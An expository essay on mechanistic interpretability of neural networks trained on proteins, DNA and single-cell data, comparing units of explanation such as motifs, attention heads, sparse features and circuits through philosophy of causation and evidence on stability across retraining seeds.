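# Choosing the unit of explanation for neural networks trained on biological data

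## Biological models and the parts they can be explained by

Biological models are neural networks trained on biological data, such as protein sequences, DNA or counts of the RNA in single cells. Researchers use them to predict how a protein folds, what a mutation does or which new molecule might bind a target. These predictions don't come with an explanation of how the network produced them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for that explanation in the numbers the network computes between its input and its output.

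The unit of explanation is the kind of part that an explanation identifies as responsible for a model's behavior. There are at least seven candidates. Genes, motifs (short recurring sequence patterns) and pathways (curated sets of genes or proteins that work together) come from biology, while attention heads, sparse features, manifolds and circuits describe the network. The available units depend on the model.

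### Three families of model

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each position, or residue. Protein language models treat these strings as text. ESM-2, a standard subject of interpretability work on proteins, learns by filling in blanks. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026) describes a training procedure that hides about 15% of the residues and has the model predict them from the rest of the chain, on both sides of each gap. The training uses no labels for a protein's structure or function, but researchers can still recover from the model's internal numbers which residues touch each other in the folded protein.

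ESMC is a newer model in the same line, trained on the same kind of task. Biohub (2026), a non-profit research organisation, trained it on about 2.8 billion sequences. Its documentation page, *ESMC 600M*, lists three sizes, from 300 million parameters in 30 layers to 6 billion in 80. The smallest ESM-2 has 8 million parameters in six layers, which is why so much of the detailed work uses it.

Genomic models read DNA and predict either more of the sequence or laboratory measurements. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, is a language model that reads a DNA sequence letter by letter and predicts the next letter. *Foundation models in plant molecular biology* reports that Evo 2 was trained on over 9.3 trillion letters from species across all domains of life and can read up to a million letters at a time. AlphaGenome, from Google DeepMind, also reads a million letters but predicts laboratory measurements.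 Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, describe 5,930 outputs for human DNA and 1,128 for mouse. Each output is a "track", a series of values along the genome for a measurement such as how much RNA a cell type makes from each stretch or how open the DNA is to binding proteins.

If a short DNA pattern raises one of AlphaGenome's outputs, the effect already has a biological name, such as more RNA in liver cells. In Evo 2, the same pattern changes the probability of a later DNA letter, and a researcher has to work out what that change means biologically. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why models trained on measurements still dominate the study of gene regulation. Evolution preserves the function of regulatory DNA more than its exact letters,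 so a model trained to reconstruct letters mostly learns background.

The input to a single-cell model is one cell, represented as a list of genes with some record of how active each gene is. Geneformer receives the genes ranked by their activity relative to each gene's usual level, and predicts genes missing from the list. scGPT receives an activity value for each gene and predicts values that have been hidden. In both models, a gene is a vocabulary item, much as a word is in a text model.

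### One input through a transformer

Most of these models are transformers or contain transformer layers. One example is the smallest ESM-2, given the start of the insulin sequence, MALWMRLLPLLA, with the first M hidden.

The model first splits its input into tokens. In ESM-2, each residue is a token, and there are special tokens for the start of a sequence and for a masked residue. Evo 2 uses single DNA letters as tokens, the model in *A foundational large language model for edible plant genomes* uses blocks of six letters, and the single-cell models use genes.

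Each token then becomes a vector, here of 320 numbers. The vector at one position after a given layer is an activation. It is best to picture it as a running total, and the usual name for that total is the residual stream, because each layer reads from it and adds something back. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does this at position *i*:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + attention(x₁, …, xₙ)ᵢ

x″ᵢ = x′ᵢ + feedforward(x′ᵢ)

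Attention is the only step in which positions exchange information. It consists of several heads working side by side. Each head computes three smaller vectors at every position: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The weight with which position *i* draws on position *j* is

wᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

where *d* is the length of the query and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head sums the values by these weights and writes the result into the residual stream at *i*. ESM-2 also rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on where the token stands, so a head can respond to position as well as content. The feed-forward block then transforms each position on its own.

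After six such layers, the model converts the final activation at the hidden position into a score for every amino acid, then converts the scores into probabilities. The top prediction for insulin should be M.

Not every biological model is built only from transformer blocks. AlphaGenome uses convolutions (filters that slide along the sequence) for local patterns and transformer blocks for longer distances. Evo 2 combines convolution with attention. *Transformer models in genomics* points out that most of the genomic models built for very long inputs are not transformers; HyenaDNA, for example, replaces attention entirely. A network without attention has no attention heads to use as units of explanation, but it still has activations, so units defined on activations apply to more models. In *Interpreting Evo 2*, the company Goodfire describes choosing layer 26, a convolutional layer, because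 the features there looked the most biologically interesting.

### Seven units

| Unit | What it is | Where it lies | Given or learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene | A stretch of DNA that a cell copies into RNA, usually to make a protein | The input: a token in single-cell models, a region of the sequence in genomic ones | Given |
| Motif | A short recurring sequence pattern, such as the site where a regulatory protein binds | The input sequence | Either: researchers take it from a catalogue or extract it from the model's responses |
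| Pathway | A set of genes or proteins recorded as working together in one biological process | A curated database, outside the model unless its designers wire it in | Given, by curators |
| Attention head | A component that moves information between positions | The model's machinery | The slot is given by the design; training determines what it does |
| Sparse feature | One direction in a large dictionary, with its strength on each input | Activation space | Learned, by a second network |
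| Manifold | A curved, low-dimensional surface along which some quantity varies continuously | Activation space | Learned: researchers fit it to activations |
| Circuit | A set of components and connections that together compute a behaviour | The model's machinery | Training forms it; researchers have to find it |

Some units in such a list nest inside others. A motif can lie inside a gene, a gene can belong to a pathway, and a head can be part of a circuit. But the biological units don't nest with the parts of the network, so the list as a whole isn't a single scale from small to large. Grouping heads into larger parts never produces a pathway, because a pathway is an entry that people wrote in a catalogue, and a head is a part of the network that might serve dozens of pathways or none.

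Sparse features are the most unusual of the seven because the original network does not contain them as separate parts. They come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, whose size researchers choose. Setlur and colleagues used 10,240 entries for each layer of the smallest ESM-2, 32 times the 320 numbers in each activation. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), the dictionary for layer 60 of the largest ESMC turns 2,560 numbers into 16,384 features, exactly 64 of which are active at any residue. Agents built on the language model GPT-5 then wrote descriptions of the features. A label like "ligand-binding site" therefore depends on two networks besides ESMC, the autoencoder that produced the feature and the language model that named it.

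Researchers often use the biological units again when they name the features. Setlur and colleagues tested each feature separately against motifs, entries in the protein database InterPro, position in the chain and the local shape of the protein's backbone. In layer 6, motifs had a statistically significant association with 77% of the features, residue-level InterPro entries with 68% and backbone shape with 94%. Many features are counted in more than one of these shares. An association was counted if it beat a shuffled control, which is weak evidence of how well the label predicts where the feature is active. A motif is one of several descriptions that might fit a feature, and features that share a database entry can still differ in the backbone shapes they respond to.

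A model's input type rules out some units of explanation. Geneformer receives no DNA or protein sequences, so its input contains no sequence motifs. ESM-2 receives one protein at a time, so it is poorly suited to explanations in terms of pathways. The choice among the remaining units depends on the purpose of the explanation.

### Causes in the model and causes in the cell

Researchers study the internals of biological models either to learn what the network computes, perhaps to find out when its predictions will fail, or to learn biology. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025) describes the second aim as "studying the model to study the biology", in the hope that a network trained on millions of proteins has learned undescribed regularities. Finding something in the model that changes the network's output when altered does not guarantee that a researcher has found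 a cause of changes in the cell or organism.

The hidden M in the insulin example shows how much the biological explanation for a residue can differ from the explanation for a model's prediction of it. Cells usually start building a protein at the RNA sequence AUG, which codes for methionine (M), so proteins typically begin with methionine, although enzymes often cut it off later. In *Retrieval and competition*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) traced how the smallest ESM-2 model arrives at the same letter. They hid the first residue of 63 test sequences, including shuffled proteins and random strings. The model ranked methionine first in 57 of them and second in the other six, which each repeated a single amino acid. It also predicted methionine for most of 500 proteins whose true first residue is something else.

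They then used ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component and measuring what changes. They set each of the twelve attention and feed-forward blocks to zero in turn, at the hidden position only. Only the attention block of layer 6 mattered widely, and zeroing it broke the methionine prediction in 91% of sequences. Most of that effect came from the block's eighth head, which draws almost entirely on the marker placed before every sequence. To find out what restricts the effect to the start of the chain, they used activation patching, which replaces an activation with the one computed on another input, here a run with the gap somewhere else in the chain. Swapping the activation at the marker did little, but swapping the one at the hidden position fully restored the methionine prediction, so the signal depends on the gap being in first place.

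Roughly, ESM-2 predicts methionine because the position is first, though other parts of the network can override this. A cell puts methionine there because the RNA has a start codon, which ESM-2 never receives. Disabling the eighth head changes the model's prediction but nothing in the cell. The two explanations agree on ordinary proteins, where methionine is common at the first position, but differ on the unusual proteins that interest biologists. Jedryszek and Crook established how a six-layer network makes this prediction, and a larger one might do it differently.

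Experiments on a model's input show how the model responds, which is easy to mistake for how a cell would respond because the experiments resemble laboratory work. A researcher can delete a motif from a DNA sequence, rerun a model such as AlphaGenome and read off the predicted drop in gene activity. Nagai and colleagues specify that this isolates a causal effect "through the lens of the model". The model's response does sometimes match the biology. In one form of leukaemia, a small insertion in the DNA switches on the cancer gene *TAL1*, about 7,500 letters away. AlphaGenome predicts the increase in the gene's activity, and mutating the sequence letter by letter in the computer points to a binding site for the regulatory protein MYB. Earlier laboratory work on the insertion gives us reason to believe that the same thing happens in patients' cells.

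Single-cell models are a harder case. Suppose one regulator switches on two genes. Their expression rises and falls together, so a network that fills in missing values can do well by predicting either from the other, even though silencing one in a real cell might not affect the other. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, review evidence that attention patterns in Geneformer and scGPT reflect such co-expression, and that these kinds of models do not yet beat simpler baselines at predicting the effects of perturbing a gene. They conclude that interpretability is about "interpreting the model, not the world". That seems right about what the methods establish by themselves. They could still lead to a discovery about cells, but establishing it would require evidence from cells.

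An explanation of the model can also fail tests that involve only the model, such as retraining and intervention. Retraining starts from a different seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights. The explanation may not hold for the new network, which can reach the same predictions with its parts arranged differently. Intervention means altering a part and measuring the effect. The explanation may fail this test because the part only accompanied the behaviour, or because other parts make up for its loss.

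Good performance across seeds does not establish which parts explain a model's predictions. Avsec and colleagues usually trained four copies of each AlphaGenome design to compare accuracy, but equally accurate copies can differ internally. One successful intervention is not enough either, because the parts it identifies can depend on where components are zeroed. When Jedryszek and Crook zeroed components only at the hidden position, the core of the methionine circuit was a pair of attention heads, in layers 1 and 6. When they zeroed components at every position in the same network, the same prediction also required the feed-forward blocks of early layers.

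## What makes one unit of explanation better than another

A single prediction can have several true explanations. When AlphaGenome predicts that a small insertion near *TAL1* will raise the gene's activity, a researcher could explain this by the inserted letters, the MYB binding site they form, or whichever attention heads carry information from that site to the gene. Researchers need criteria for choosing among these, and the unit they choose should remain valid when someone retrains the network or alters its parts.

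Findings about a model's internals can also be graded by how much they establish. The weakest finding is that a biological property is decodable, meaning that a small classifier can recover it from the model's activations. The second grade is that a part of the network has a coherent biological interpretation, and the third is that the part adds information beyond simple baselines and known confounders. The fourth is that altering the part changes what the model computes. The fifth is that the result carries over to other data, models or species, or becomes a tool that works without the model. The highest grade is a prediction of an unknown biological fact that holds up in an experiment designed before anyone knew the answer.

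These grades aren't enough to choose a unit, because an attention head and a sparse feature could both reach the fourth grade for the same prediction. Philosophers of science have long debated a similar choice, usually whether biology or psychology can explain an event better than physics can. Much of that debate also applies to neural networks.

### Stability, specificity and proportionality

According to the philosopher James Woodward, X causes Y if an intervention that changes X alone would change Y in some background circumstances. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, stresses that this definition is easy to satisfy. X can be anything with at least two possible values, and it is enough that one change to X would alter Y in one set of circumstances. A gene, a motif, the output of an attention head and the strength of a sparse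 feature can all qualify as causes of the same prediction. Woodward therefore compares causes by three other properties: stability, specificity and proportionality.

A causal relationship is more stable the fewer background conditions it depends on. The RNA sequence AUG codes for methionine in nearly every cell of nearly every species. The effect of a gene variant on height is much less stable, because it changes with diet and the rest of the genome. Woodward argues in *Law and Explanation in Biology* that explanatory generalisations in biology need this stability, which he calls invariance, but don't have to be laws of nature in the traditional sense. In a neural network, the background conditions are mainly the rest of the input and the state of the other components. Retraining is a more drastic change, because it replaces the whole system in which the relationship held.

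A cause is specific when its different states produce different states of the effect. Changing the letters of a gene changes the letters of the RNA that a cell copies from it. Removing RNA polymerase, the enzyme that does the copying, stops production but gives no control over which RNA the cell makes. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, applies the idea to development, where the presence of one protein can trigger the formation of an entire body part. Biologists call such a trigger permissive, in contrast to an instructive cause, which shapes the result. Ablation can easily identify permissive parts of a model. If every prediction depends on some component, removing it will also break the prediction under study, but that doesn't explain why the model preferred one amino acid to another.

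A description of a cause is proportional if it contains enough detail to account for the effect and no more. Stephen Yablo introduced proportionality in 1992 with an example about a pigeon, and most of the debate about levels of explanation centres on it.

### The pigeon argument

Sophie the pigeon has learned to peck at red targets and no others. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Intuitively, she pecked because it was red, and "because it was scarlet" is too narrow. Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, gives a precise version of the principle behind this judgement. Applied to Sophie, the argument runs as follows:

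1. A cause should be enough for its effect, and the effect should require all of it.
2. One candidate cause "screens off" another if the effect would still have occurred with the one and without the other.
3. Something is a cause only if none of its parts screens it off, and only if it screens off whatever it is part of. "Part" here refers to detail: being red is part of being scarlet, because scarlet is red plus a particular shade.
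4. If the target had been red without being scarlet, Sophie would still have pecked. Red therefore screens off scarlet, and scarlet is not the cause.
5. If the target had been coloured without being red, she would not have pecked. Being coloured therefore doesn't screen off being red.
6. Of the three descriptions, only "red" passes.

In the *TAL1* prediction, the exact inserted letters correspond to scarlet, a MYB binding site to red, and any insertion to coloured. A researcher could give AlphaGenome a different insertion that also creates a MYB site, then a neutral insertion of the same length. If AlphaGenome still predicts the rise with the first but not with the second, the MYB site is the proportional explanation.

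Yablo's principle compares a candidate only with its own parts and with the wholes it belongs to. He rejects a stronger rule, which he calls superproportionality, that would make a cause beat every other candidate. To show why, he supposes that each candidate is as likely as not to screen off any given rival, and that these chances are independent. A candidate then has a 1 in 4 chance of surviving one rival, and the chance that all *n* candidates eliminate one another is

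(1 − (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ

This comes to 56% for two candidates and 98% for five. Yablo calls these statistics crude, but they illustrate how easily the stronger rule could leave an effect with no cause.

Under this restriction, we can use proportionality to compare a motif with its exact letters, or a broad sparse feature for immune response with a narrower one for a single immune signal, but not to rank a gene against an attention head, because neither is a more detailed description of the other. Franklin-Hall similarly limits Woodward's version to comparing coarse and fine descriptions of one cause, which excludes comparing a whole system with its inner workings. On Woodward's account, the inner workings always explain better than the whole system, since knowing them lets us answer more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A circuit of any size would therefore explain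 better than a rule that only links input to output.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a disproportionate explanation is false or just less good. Woodward's essay *Proportionality* (2021) discusses an objection by Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. Suppose a quantity Y equals 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. It seems wrong to call "X = 3 caused Y = 6" false just because X = 22 would also have caused Y = 6. In the genetic code, for example, six RNA triplets code for leucine, and each one still causes the cell to add leucine when it occurs.

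Woodward accepts the point and treats proportionality as a matter of degree. He says a causal claim can go wrong by asserting a dependence that doesn't exist, as "Sophie pecks at any coloured target" does, or by omitting dependences that do exist, as the scarlet explanation omits the other reds. Only the first error makes the claim false. Thomas Bontly objects that the preference for proportional causes comes from ordinary rules of conversation and isn't about causation. Even if he is right, a researcher who reports only the exact letters of the insertion leaves out information a reader could use.

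### The problem of choosing variables

Franklin-Hall objects that proportionality, as Woodward defined it in 2010, can't select a level of explanation. His definition requires a one-to-one match between the alternative states of the cause and those of the effect. She points out that a researcher can always produce such a match at a low level by choosing the contrast carefully. For example, if the only alternatives are a scarlet target and a cyan one, scarlet goes with pecking and cyan with not pecking, so this explanation satisfies the definition as well as one that contrasts red with non-red.

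Many experiments on neural networks compare two inputs. Activation patching, for example, often uses a pair such as one DNA sequence with a binding site and one without it. The result can show that the difference between the two inputs matters without showing how much of that difference matters. Finding that out requires more comparisons, particularly between inputs that share the proposed cause and differ in everything else.

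Requiring the cause variable to cover every way the effect could come about would rule out the scarlet and cyan contrast, but Franklin-Hall shows that this fix makes explanations too broad. Suppose Sophie would also peck if someone offered her food, tickled her chin or stimulated her cerebellum. The best explanation of her pecking would then be that she saw red, was offered food, was tickled or had her cerebellum stimulated. Scientists don't explain events this way, because such an explanation doesn't identify which of these things happened.

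Adding stability as a criterion doesn't solve the problem either. The long "or" explanation is less stable than the simple red one, since each route to pecking depends on its own background conditions, such as light for seeing and air flow for smelling. But we can write those conditions into the cause, which then becomes "one of the complete circumstances in which this pigeon pecks". This explains almost nothing, even though it is proportional, exhaustive and perfectly stable.

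A researcher could define a unit as "any internal state that leads ESM-2 to predict methionine". Putting the network in such a state would make it predict methionine every time, and the unit would exist in every retrained copy that makes the prediction. High scores on intervention and retraining tests therefore don't show that a unit is a good one unless there are also limits on which units researchers may propose.

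Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that Woodward's account already contains the limit, because it aims to identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. "Red" shows that the target's colour is what to change, and covers the full range of colours that would or would not have worked. The long "or" explanation lumps colour together with tickling and food, so it is a poor guide to what should have been different on this occasion. Blanchard also reports that Woodward has since revised his definition and dropped the one-to-one requirement. The revised version allows coarse variables but gives researchers less reason to think they must use them.

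Blanchard's reply seems right about the pigeon, where everyone agrees that colour and tickling are separate things to manipulate. It is less conclusive for a network, where what counts as a separate thing to manipulate is in dispute. One sparse autoencoder might represent part of an activation with a single "immune response" direction, while another uses several narrower directions, and researchers could intervene on either set.

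Franklin-Hall considers two other ways to limit the variables. One is metaphysical and admits only "natural" properties, an idea associated with the philosopher David Lewis. The other is pragmatic, such as John Campbell's preference for variables that people can currently manipulate. Franklin-Hall has doubts about both. A list of natural properties copied from what scientists already use adds little, and Campbell's rule would make the best explanation of an event depend on which instruments exist at the time.

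### Parts, roles and underdetermination

Explaining a network in terms of circuits also requires a way to decide what belongs to a circuit. The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for mechanisms in neuroscience, which he called mutual manipulability. A component belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if it is part of the system, changing the component changes the behaviour, and changing the behaviour changes the component. In a standard kind of example from spatial memory, damaging the hippocampus impairs a rat's ability to find its way through a maze, and setting the rat to work in a maze changes activity in the hippocampus.

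Zeroing the eighth head in layer 6 provides evidence about whether the head affects the methionine prediction. To complete the test, a researcher would check that the head's output differs between inputs on which the network predicts methionine and inputs on which it doesn't. The test excludes parts that react to a behaviour without contributing to it, and parts that are necessary but do the same thing on every input. Its weakness is that researchers can't change the behaviour without changing some parts directly. A new input alters activations throughout the network, so many components may pass.

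Passing also gives little information about what a component does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that the effect of an intervention is often compatible with several accounts of the component's role. They cite zebra finches, in which briefly silencing one brain region stops song immediately, but song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect reflects more than that region's function.

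Hu and colleagues describe sparse features as underdetermined because a network's activations don't have a unique decomposition into features. Two dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations from different features, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the features the network uses. The results of activation patching can also change with how researchers corrupt the input and which score they use.

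More experiments can narrow the options. Hu and colleagues describe a study of how mice plan movements, which involves matching regions in both halves of the brain. Each region might have maintained the plan alone, the two might have held redundant copies, or they might have depended on each other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern recovered quickly. When they silenced both, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. Together, the results supported the explanation that the regions are partly redundant and can restore each other, which neither result would have established alone. This kind of underdetermination is a reason to design experiments that distinguish between rival explanations. It would be a deeper problem if two explanations agreed on every possible intervention, but researchers rarely come close to testing that.

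### Five criteria for a biological model

These arguments suggest five working criteria for a unit of explanation: it should be faithful, improve on simpler baselines, be proportionate to the question, be more stable than expected by chance, and have a usable link to measurable biology.

An explanation is faithful if it reproduces what the model does, including when someone alters the unit it names. Interchange interventions are among the stricter tests. In this form of activation patching, researchers compare the new output with the one the explanation predicts. The explanation fails if the output stays the same or moves in an unexpected direction. An unchanged output can be misleading, though. Hu and colleagues cite work in which later parts of a network partly compensated for the loss of attention heads, by an amount that varied between inputs.

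A unit should also give researchers information that a simpler baseline doesn't. Suppose the genes that most activate a sparse feature in Geneformer belong to an immune pathway. The feature seems to represent immunity, but the same genes might also be highly expressed or have more database entries than most. If average expression predicts the feature's activity as well as pathway membership does, the pathway label fails this criterion, even if its statistical association is strong.

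Researchers can assess proportionality only after stating the question. "Why did this insertion raise the prediction?" and "Which insertions would raise it?" may need different amounts of detail. An explanation fails if it implies an effect that doesn't occur, or if it omits other states that would answer the same question. To check whether finer detail is superfluous, researchers can hold the proposed unit fixed and vary the details within it, for example by changing individual letters of a binding site that still binds its protein. If the prediction changes, those details matter and the unit is too coarse.

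A unit is stable beyond chance only if researchers who retrain the network from new seeds find a match for it more often than they find matches for arbitrary units using the same search. This comparison is needed because a search through 16,384 sparse features is likely to find something that resembles the original unit by chance.

Researchers who want to learn biology also need a unit that is linked to something they can measure or alter in a cell. A sequence motif meets this criterion because a laboratory can mutate it. A sparse feature meets it if its activity implies, for instance, that a particular residue binds a metal. It doesn't if its label is fitted to known proteins after the fact and implies no measurement that could contradict it. Hu and colleagues suggest testing such predictions independently of the interpretability analysis and, where possible, of the model. A researcher who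 only wants to know when ESM-2 will make mistakes doesn't need this criterion.

### When the criteria conflict

No unit is likely to do best on every criterion. The explanation "ESM-2 predicts methionine because the residue is first" is coarse and would probably also hold for a retrained copy, but it doesn't show where to intervene in the network. Naming a pair of attention heads in layers 1 and 6 shows where, but the same pair might not perform that function after retraining.

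Hu and colleagues cite evidence of this pattern in other networks. A circuit's general algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, while the components that implemented it changed. In independently trained sparse autoencoders, individual features could be unstable even when the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. The pattern arises partly because vaguer descriptions are easier to match. For example, the explanation "the prediction depends on the network's weights" would remain true after every retraining, so a high reappearance rate means little without a measure of how much the explanation rules out.

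There is a similar trade-off between faithfulness and simplicity. The complete network reproduces its own behaviour perfectly, and researchers lose some of that accuracy whenever they leave parts out to make the explanation simple enough for a person to follow. Reporting a circuit's size alongside its faithfulness lets readers see how much accuracy was lost in making it smaller.

Coarse units aren't more stable in every way, however. Franklin-Hall's long "or" explanation was less stable than the simple red one, and a pathway in a biological model could have the same problem. Its database entry stays the same however often the model is retrained, but the pathway might affect predictions through different genes in different cell types. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, proposes that trade-offs between abstraction and stability can provide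 a principled way to select the causes in an explanation. Applying the idea to networks would require a way to weigh abstraction against stability, and the right weights may differ between someone checking a model for errors and someone choosing a laboratory experiment.

### One natural unit or several

Some researchers hope to avoid the trade-off by finding a natural unit, the one in which the network itself carries out its computation. The argument is that a trained network has a definite structure, which doesn't depend on what anyone wants to know. Only some descriptions would match that structure, and those should remain useful for new inputs and new questions. Requiring a match would also exclude artificial units, such as "any state that leads to methionine", without appealing to human interests. One version of this position claims that sparse features are the natural unit of single-cell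 models.

Early neuroscientists explained recognition through single cells that respond to a face or another object. Later work focused on information carried jointly by many cells, and then on how the activity of a whole population changes over time. Hu and colleagues find a similar sequence in research on artificial vision networks, where units that responded selectively to an object were often poor guides to what mattered for the task. But in other experiments, manipulating individual units did change the network's behaviour. Hu and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and test it by looking at neighbouring levels, for example by checking whether a population still carries the information when its most selective cells are excluded.

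On the alternative view, the right unit depends on the question. Woodward's reply to Christopher Hitchcock in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* ties proportionality to the dependences relevant to "some specified effect", so a different effect can require a different level of detail. David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, agree with Woodward that an account of causal reasoning should help people achieve their goals. On this view, a protein engineer choosing which residue to mutate and an auditor looking for proteins on which ESM-2 will make errors could reasonably use different units for the same network.

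Researchers could choose a question to suit the unit their method produces. Stating the question and the contrast before the analysis makes this much harder. Once the question is fixed, whether altering an attention head changes the prediction is a fact about the network, even though someone's interests determined which prediction to study. While there is no unique way to decompose a network into features, it seems safer to assume that the best unit depends on the question. That assumption would be much less appealing if experiments showed that one kind of unit was consistently better across different questions, models and retrainings.

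## Survival under retraining: what is repeated and what counts as the same result

Suppose a researcher finds a sparse feature in ESM-2 that is active at metal-binding residues, then repeats the work with a new seed and can't find it again. That failure means different things depending on what the new seed changed. The researcher might have retrained ESM-2 itself, retrained only the sparse autoencoder on the same activations, or rerun an analysis without retraining anything. All three are called stability across seeds, but each tests a different claim.

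### What the new seed changes

Rerunning an analysis can change its result because many methods use a random sample of inputs or a random starting point. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of how the protein language models ESM-3 and ESMC detect repeated stretches of sequence, ran its circuit search with five seeds in each model. In ESM-3, 180 attention heads appeared in at least one of the five circuits, and 149 appeared in at least four. Neurons were less consistent, with only 3,394 of 9,461 meeting the same standard. A component that appears in fewer than four circuits isn't yet an established part of the circuit in even one network, since its inclusion may depend on which inputs were sampled.

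Retraining the decomposition replaces only the second network, the one that describes the original. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. All 96 received the same activations in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. GPT-2 never changed, so a change in what it computes can't explain why a feature disappears. Activations have no unique decomposition into features, so the new autoencoder may have learned different directions. The original feature may also have been an accident of the first autoencoder's training.

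Retraining the biological model is the most demanding test, but a unit that fails it can still be a correct explanation of the original network. If a retrained ESM-2 predicted methionine without a specialised head in layer 6, the head that Jedryszek and Crook found would still serve that function in the copy they studied. The failure would show that the training data and the model's design don't always produce such a head, which matters most to someone who hopes to learn biology from the model. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) warn against treating a circuit from a model trained on data about one disease as a definitive account of that disease unless the circuit recurs across several initialisations. Even a circuit that recurs may not reflect the disease, because every copy could learn the same confounder from the same data.

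Retraining ESM-2 usually also means training a new sparse autoencoder and rerunning the analysis, so when a result fails to reappear, any of these steps may be the cause. Repeating only the later steps takes less compute and helps to separate the causes. If 70% of features reappear when only the autoencoder is new, and 65% when ESM-2 is new too, most of the loss probably comes from retraining the autoencoder.

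### Biological models in several seeds

Few developers train a large model more than once. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a suite of language models, estimated that training with 25 seeds would cost about 10 million dollars in computing, and trained one copy of each model instead.

Meier, Rao and colleagues trained five copies of ESM-1v, a protein language model with 650 million parameters, in *Language models enable zero-shot prediction of the effects of mutations*. They scored mutations in 41 laboratory data sets and compared the model's ranking with the measured one. The average correlation was 0.484 for a single copy and 0.509 for the five combined. The five must make partly different errors, because combining identical predictions would not have raised the correlation.

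*Predicting RNA-seq coverage from DNA sequence* (Linder, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) introduced Borzoi, a model that predicts how much RNA different tissues make from a stretch of DNA. The software package *borzoi-pytorch* provides four copies of the model, which all used the same split of the data, according to CREsted's documentation page *Borzoi*. Comparable public sets of copies don't appear to exist for ESM-2, Evo 2, Geneformer or scGPT, so most claims about the internal parts of those models rest on one training run.

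The most informative study of a large genomic model is *Characterizing uncertainty in predictions of genomic sequence-to-activity models*, by Bajwa, Rastogi and colleagues. They trained five copies of Basenji2, which predicts laboratory measurements from 131,072 letters of DNA. On parts of the reference genome not used in training, the predictions of two copies typically had a correlation above 0.9. But for 55% of the tested DNA variants that genetic studies link to a change in a gene's activity, the five copies did not all predict the same direction of change. All five predicted the right direction for 29% and the wrong one for 16%.

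An explanation of why one copy predicts an increase can't apply to a copy that predicts a decrease, so researchers should compare predictions before explanations and test an explanation only on inputs where the copies agree. More than a third of the unanimous predictions were wrong, however, so agreement isn't evidence of accuracy.

Bajwa and colleagues also inserted known motifs into DNA sequences and compared the predicted effects. The copies agreed more often about the direction of a whole motif's effect than about the effect of changing one letter in it. This fits the idea that coarser units are more stable, but effect size may explain part of the difference, because the copies also agreed more often about the natural variants when the predicted effect was large.

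*Find Central Dogma Again* (2025) trained two GPT-2 models on DNA, proteins and seven human languages, changing only the seed. After further training on pairs of sentences, their accuracy at matching DNA to proteins differed by more than 5%.

Researchers can retrain small networks many more times. *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* retrained P-NET, a network whose connections follow known pathways, 50 times and found that equally plausible copies could give different importance scores. Stability also depends on the explanation method. *Signal or noise?* compares methods that map the parts of a heart recording on which a network's diagnosis depends. Maps from networks with different starting weights had an average correlation of 0.29 for Guided GradCAM and 0.82 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad averages over many noisy versions of the input, which may raise agreement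 simply by blurring the maps.

### Language models in many seeds

Most evidence about retraining whole transformers comes from language models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine seeds to each of five small Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten copies of each. The seed controlled both the starting weights and the composition of the training batches. Copies of the same size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, except for two of the 50 runs, both 410-million-parameter models whose training error had spiked.

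The copies agreed much less on individual answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, settled at about 0.5. As with Basenji2, copies with similar overall performance differed on many predictions. Van der Wal and colleagues also list earlier multi-seed sets, including 25 copies of BERT and ten of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, though the developers never released the Llama copies.

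Bali and colleagues trained GPT-like models of 26 designs, making 50 copies of each design with two, four or eight layers and five of each with twelve. To compare attention heads across copies, they ran the heads on the same prompts and computed the cosine similarity between their tables of attention weights, which record how much each token draws on every other. They defined a head's stability as its highest similarity to any head in the same layer of another copy, averaged over the copies.

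In one eight-layer design, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. The dip in the middle layers was larger in deeper models. Unstable heads also affected the model's predictions more in later layers than in earlier ones, although the correlations behind this finding were small and noisy. Switching the optimiser from Adam to AdamW, which keeps weights from growing too large, made heads considerably more stable in the deeper models and barely affected performance.

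These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how unrelated heads would score. A token in a GPT-like model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first row of the attention table is the same for every head, and even unrelated heads score above zero. This row counts for more in short prompts, which might explain part of the sharp fall in stability that Bali and colleagues saw when they lengthened the prompts. They also found that heads in the first and last layers resemble their neighbours more than middle heads do. A head with many near-duplicates is easy to match well, so part of the dip in the middle layers could come from a lower chance level there.

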